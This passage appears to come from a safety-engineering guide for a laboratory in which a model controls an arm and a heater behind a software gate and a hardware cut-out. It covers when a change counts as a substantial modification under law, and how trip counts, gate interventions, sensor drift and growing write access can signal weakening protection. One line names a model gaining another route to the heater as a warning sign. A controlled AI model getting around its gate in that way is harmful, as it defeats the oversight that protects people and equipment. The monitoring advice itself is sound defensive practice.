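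Suppose a laboratory installs a model that moves the arm at 1 metre per second instead of 0.25. If the manufacturer did not plan for this speed, and the laboratory needs a laser scanner connected to the safety logic to control the added risk, the change is probably a substantial modification. Leaving out the scanner would not avoid the duty, because the definition depends on the protection the change requires.

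The batch that decomposes at 110 °C increases the risk, but the laboratory may need only to lower the cut-out's setting, without adding a protective device. The change may then fall outside the legal definition, even though using the old setting could cause an accident. The laboratory should decide whether to retest based on the hazard, and use the legal definition only to decide who has the manufacturer's duties.

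### Signs that the separation is weakening

A rising number of trips is a warning, but trips are usually too rare to prove a trend. If the cut-out trips once in one year and four times in the next, chance alone would produce such an increase about 19% of the time. The operator should still investigate, because checking a probe costs little compared with losing a batch.

Interventions by the gate give an earlier warning because they happen more often. An increase from 3 batches in 100 with an intervention to 12 in 100 would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. A decrease can also be a bad sign if someone has raised the gate's limit or given the model another way to reach the heater.

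Other warnings come from ordinary records. The heater may need more power than usual to hold the same reading, operators may reset trips without recording a cause, or the same bypass may appear every week. A growing list of accounts that can write to the controller deserves attention even if nothing has gone wrong.

Comparing the gate's thermometer with the cut-out's probe can reveal drift. If their readings normally differ by 1 °C and the difference grows to 4 °C over three months, a technician should check both against a calibrated thermometer. Adjusting one to match the other would remove the difference, but if the sensor left unadjusted was the faulty one, both would then be wrong by the same amount.
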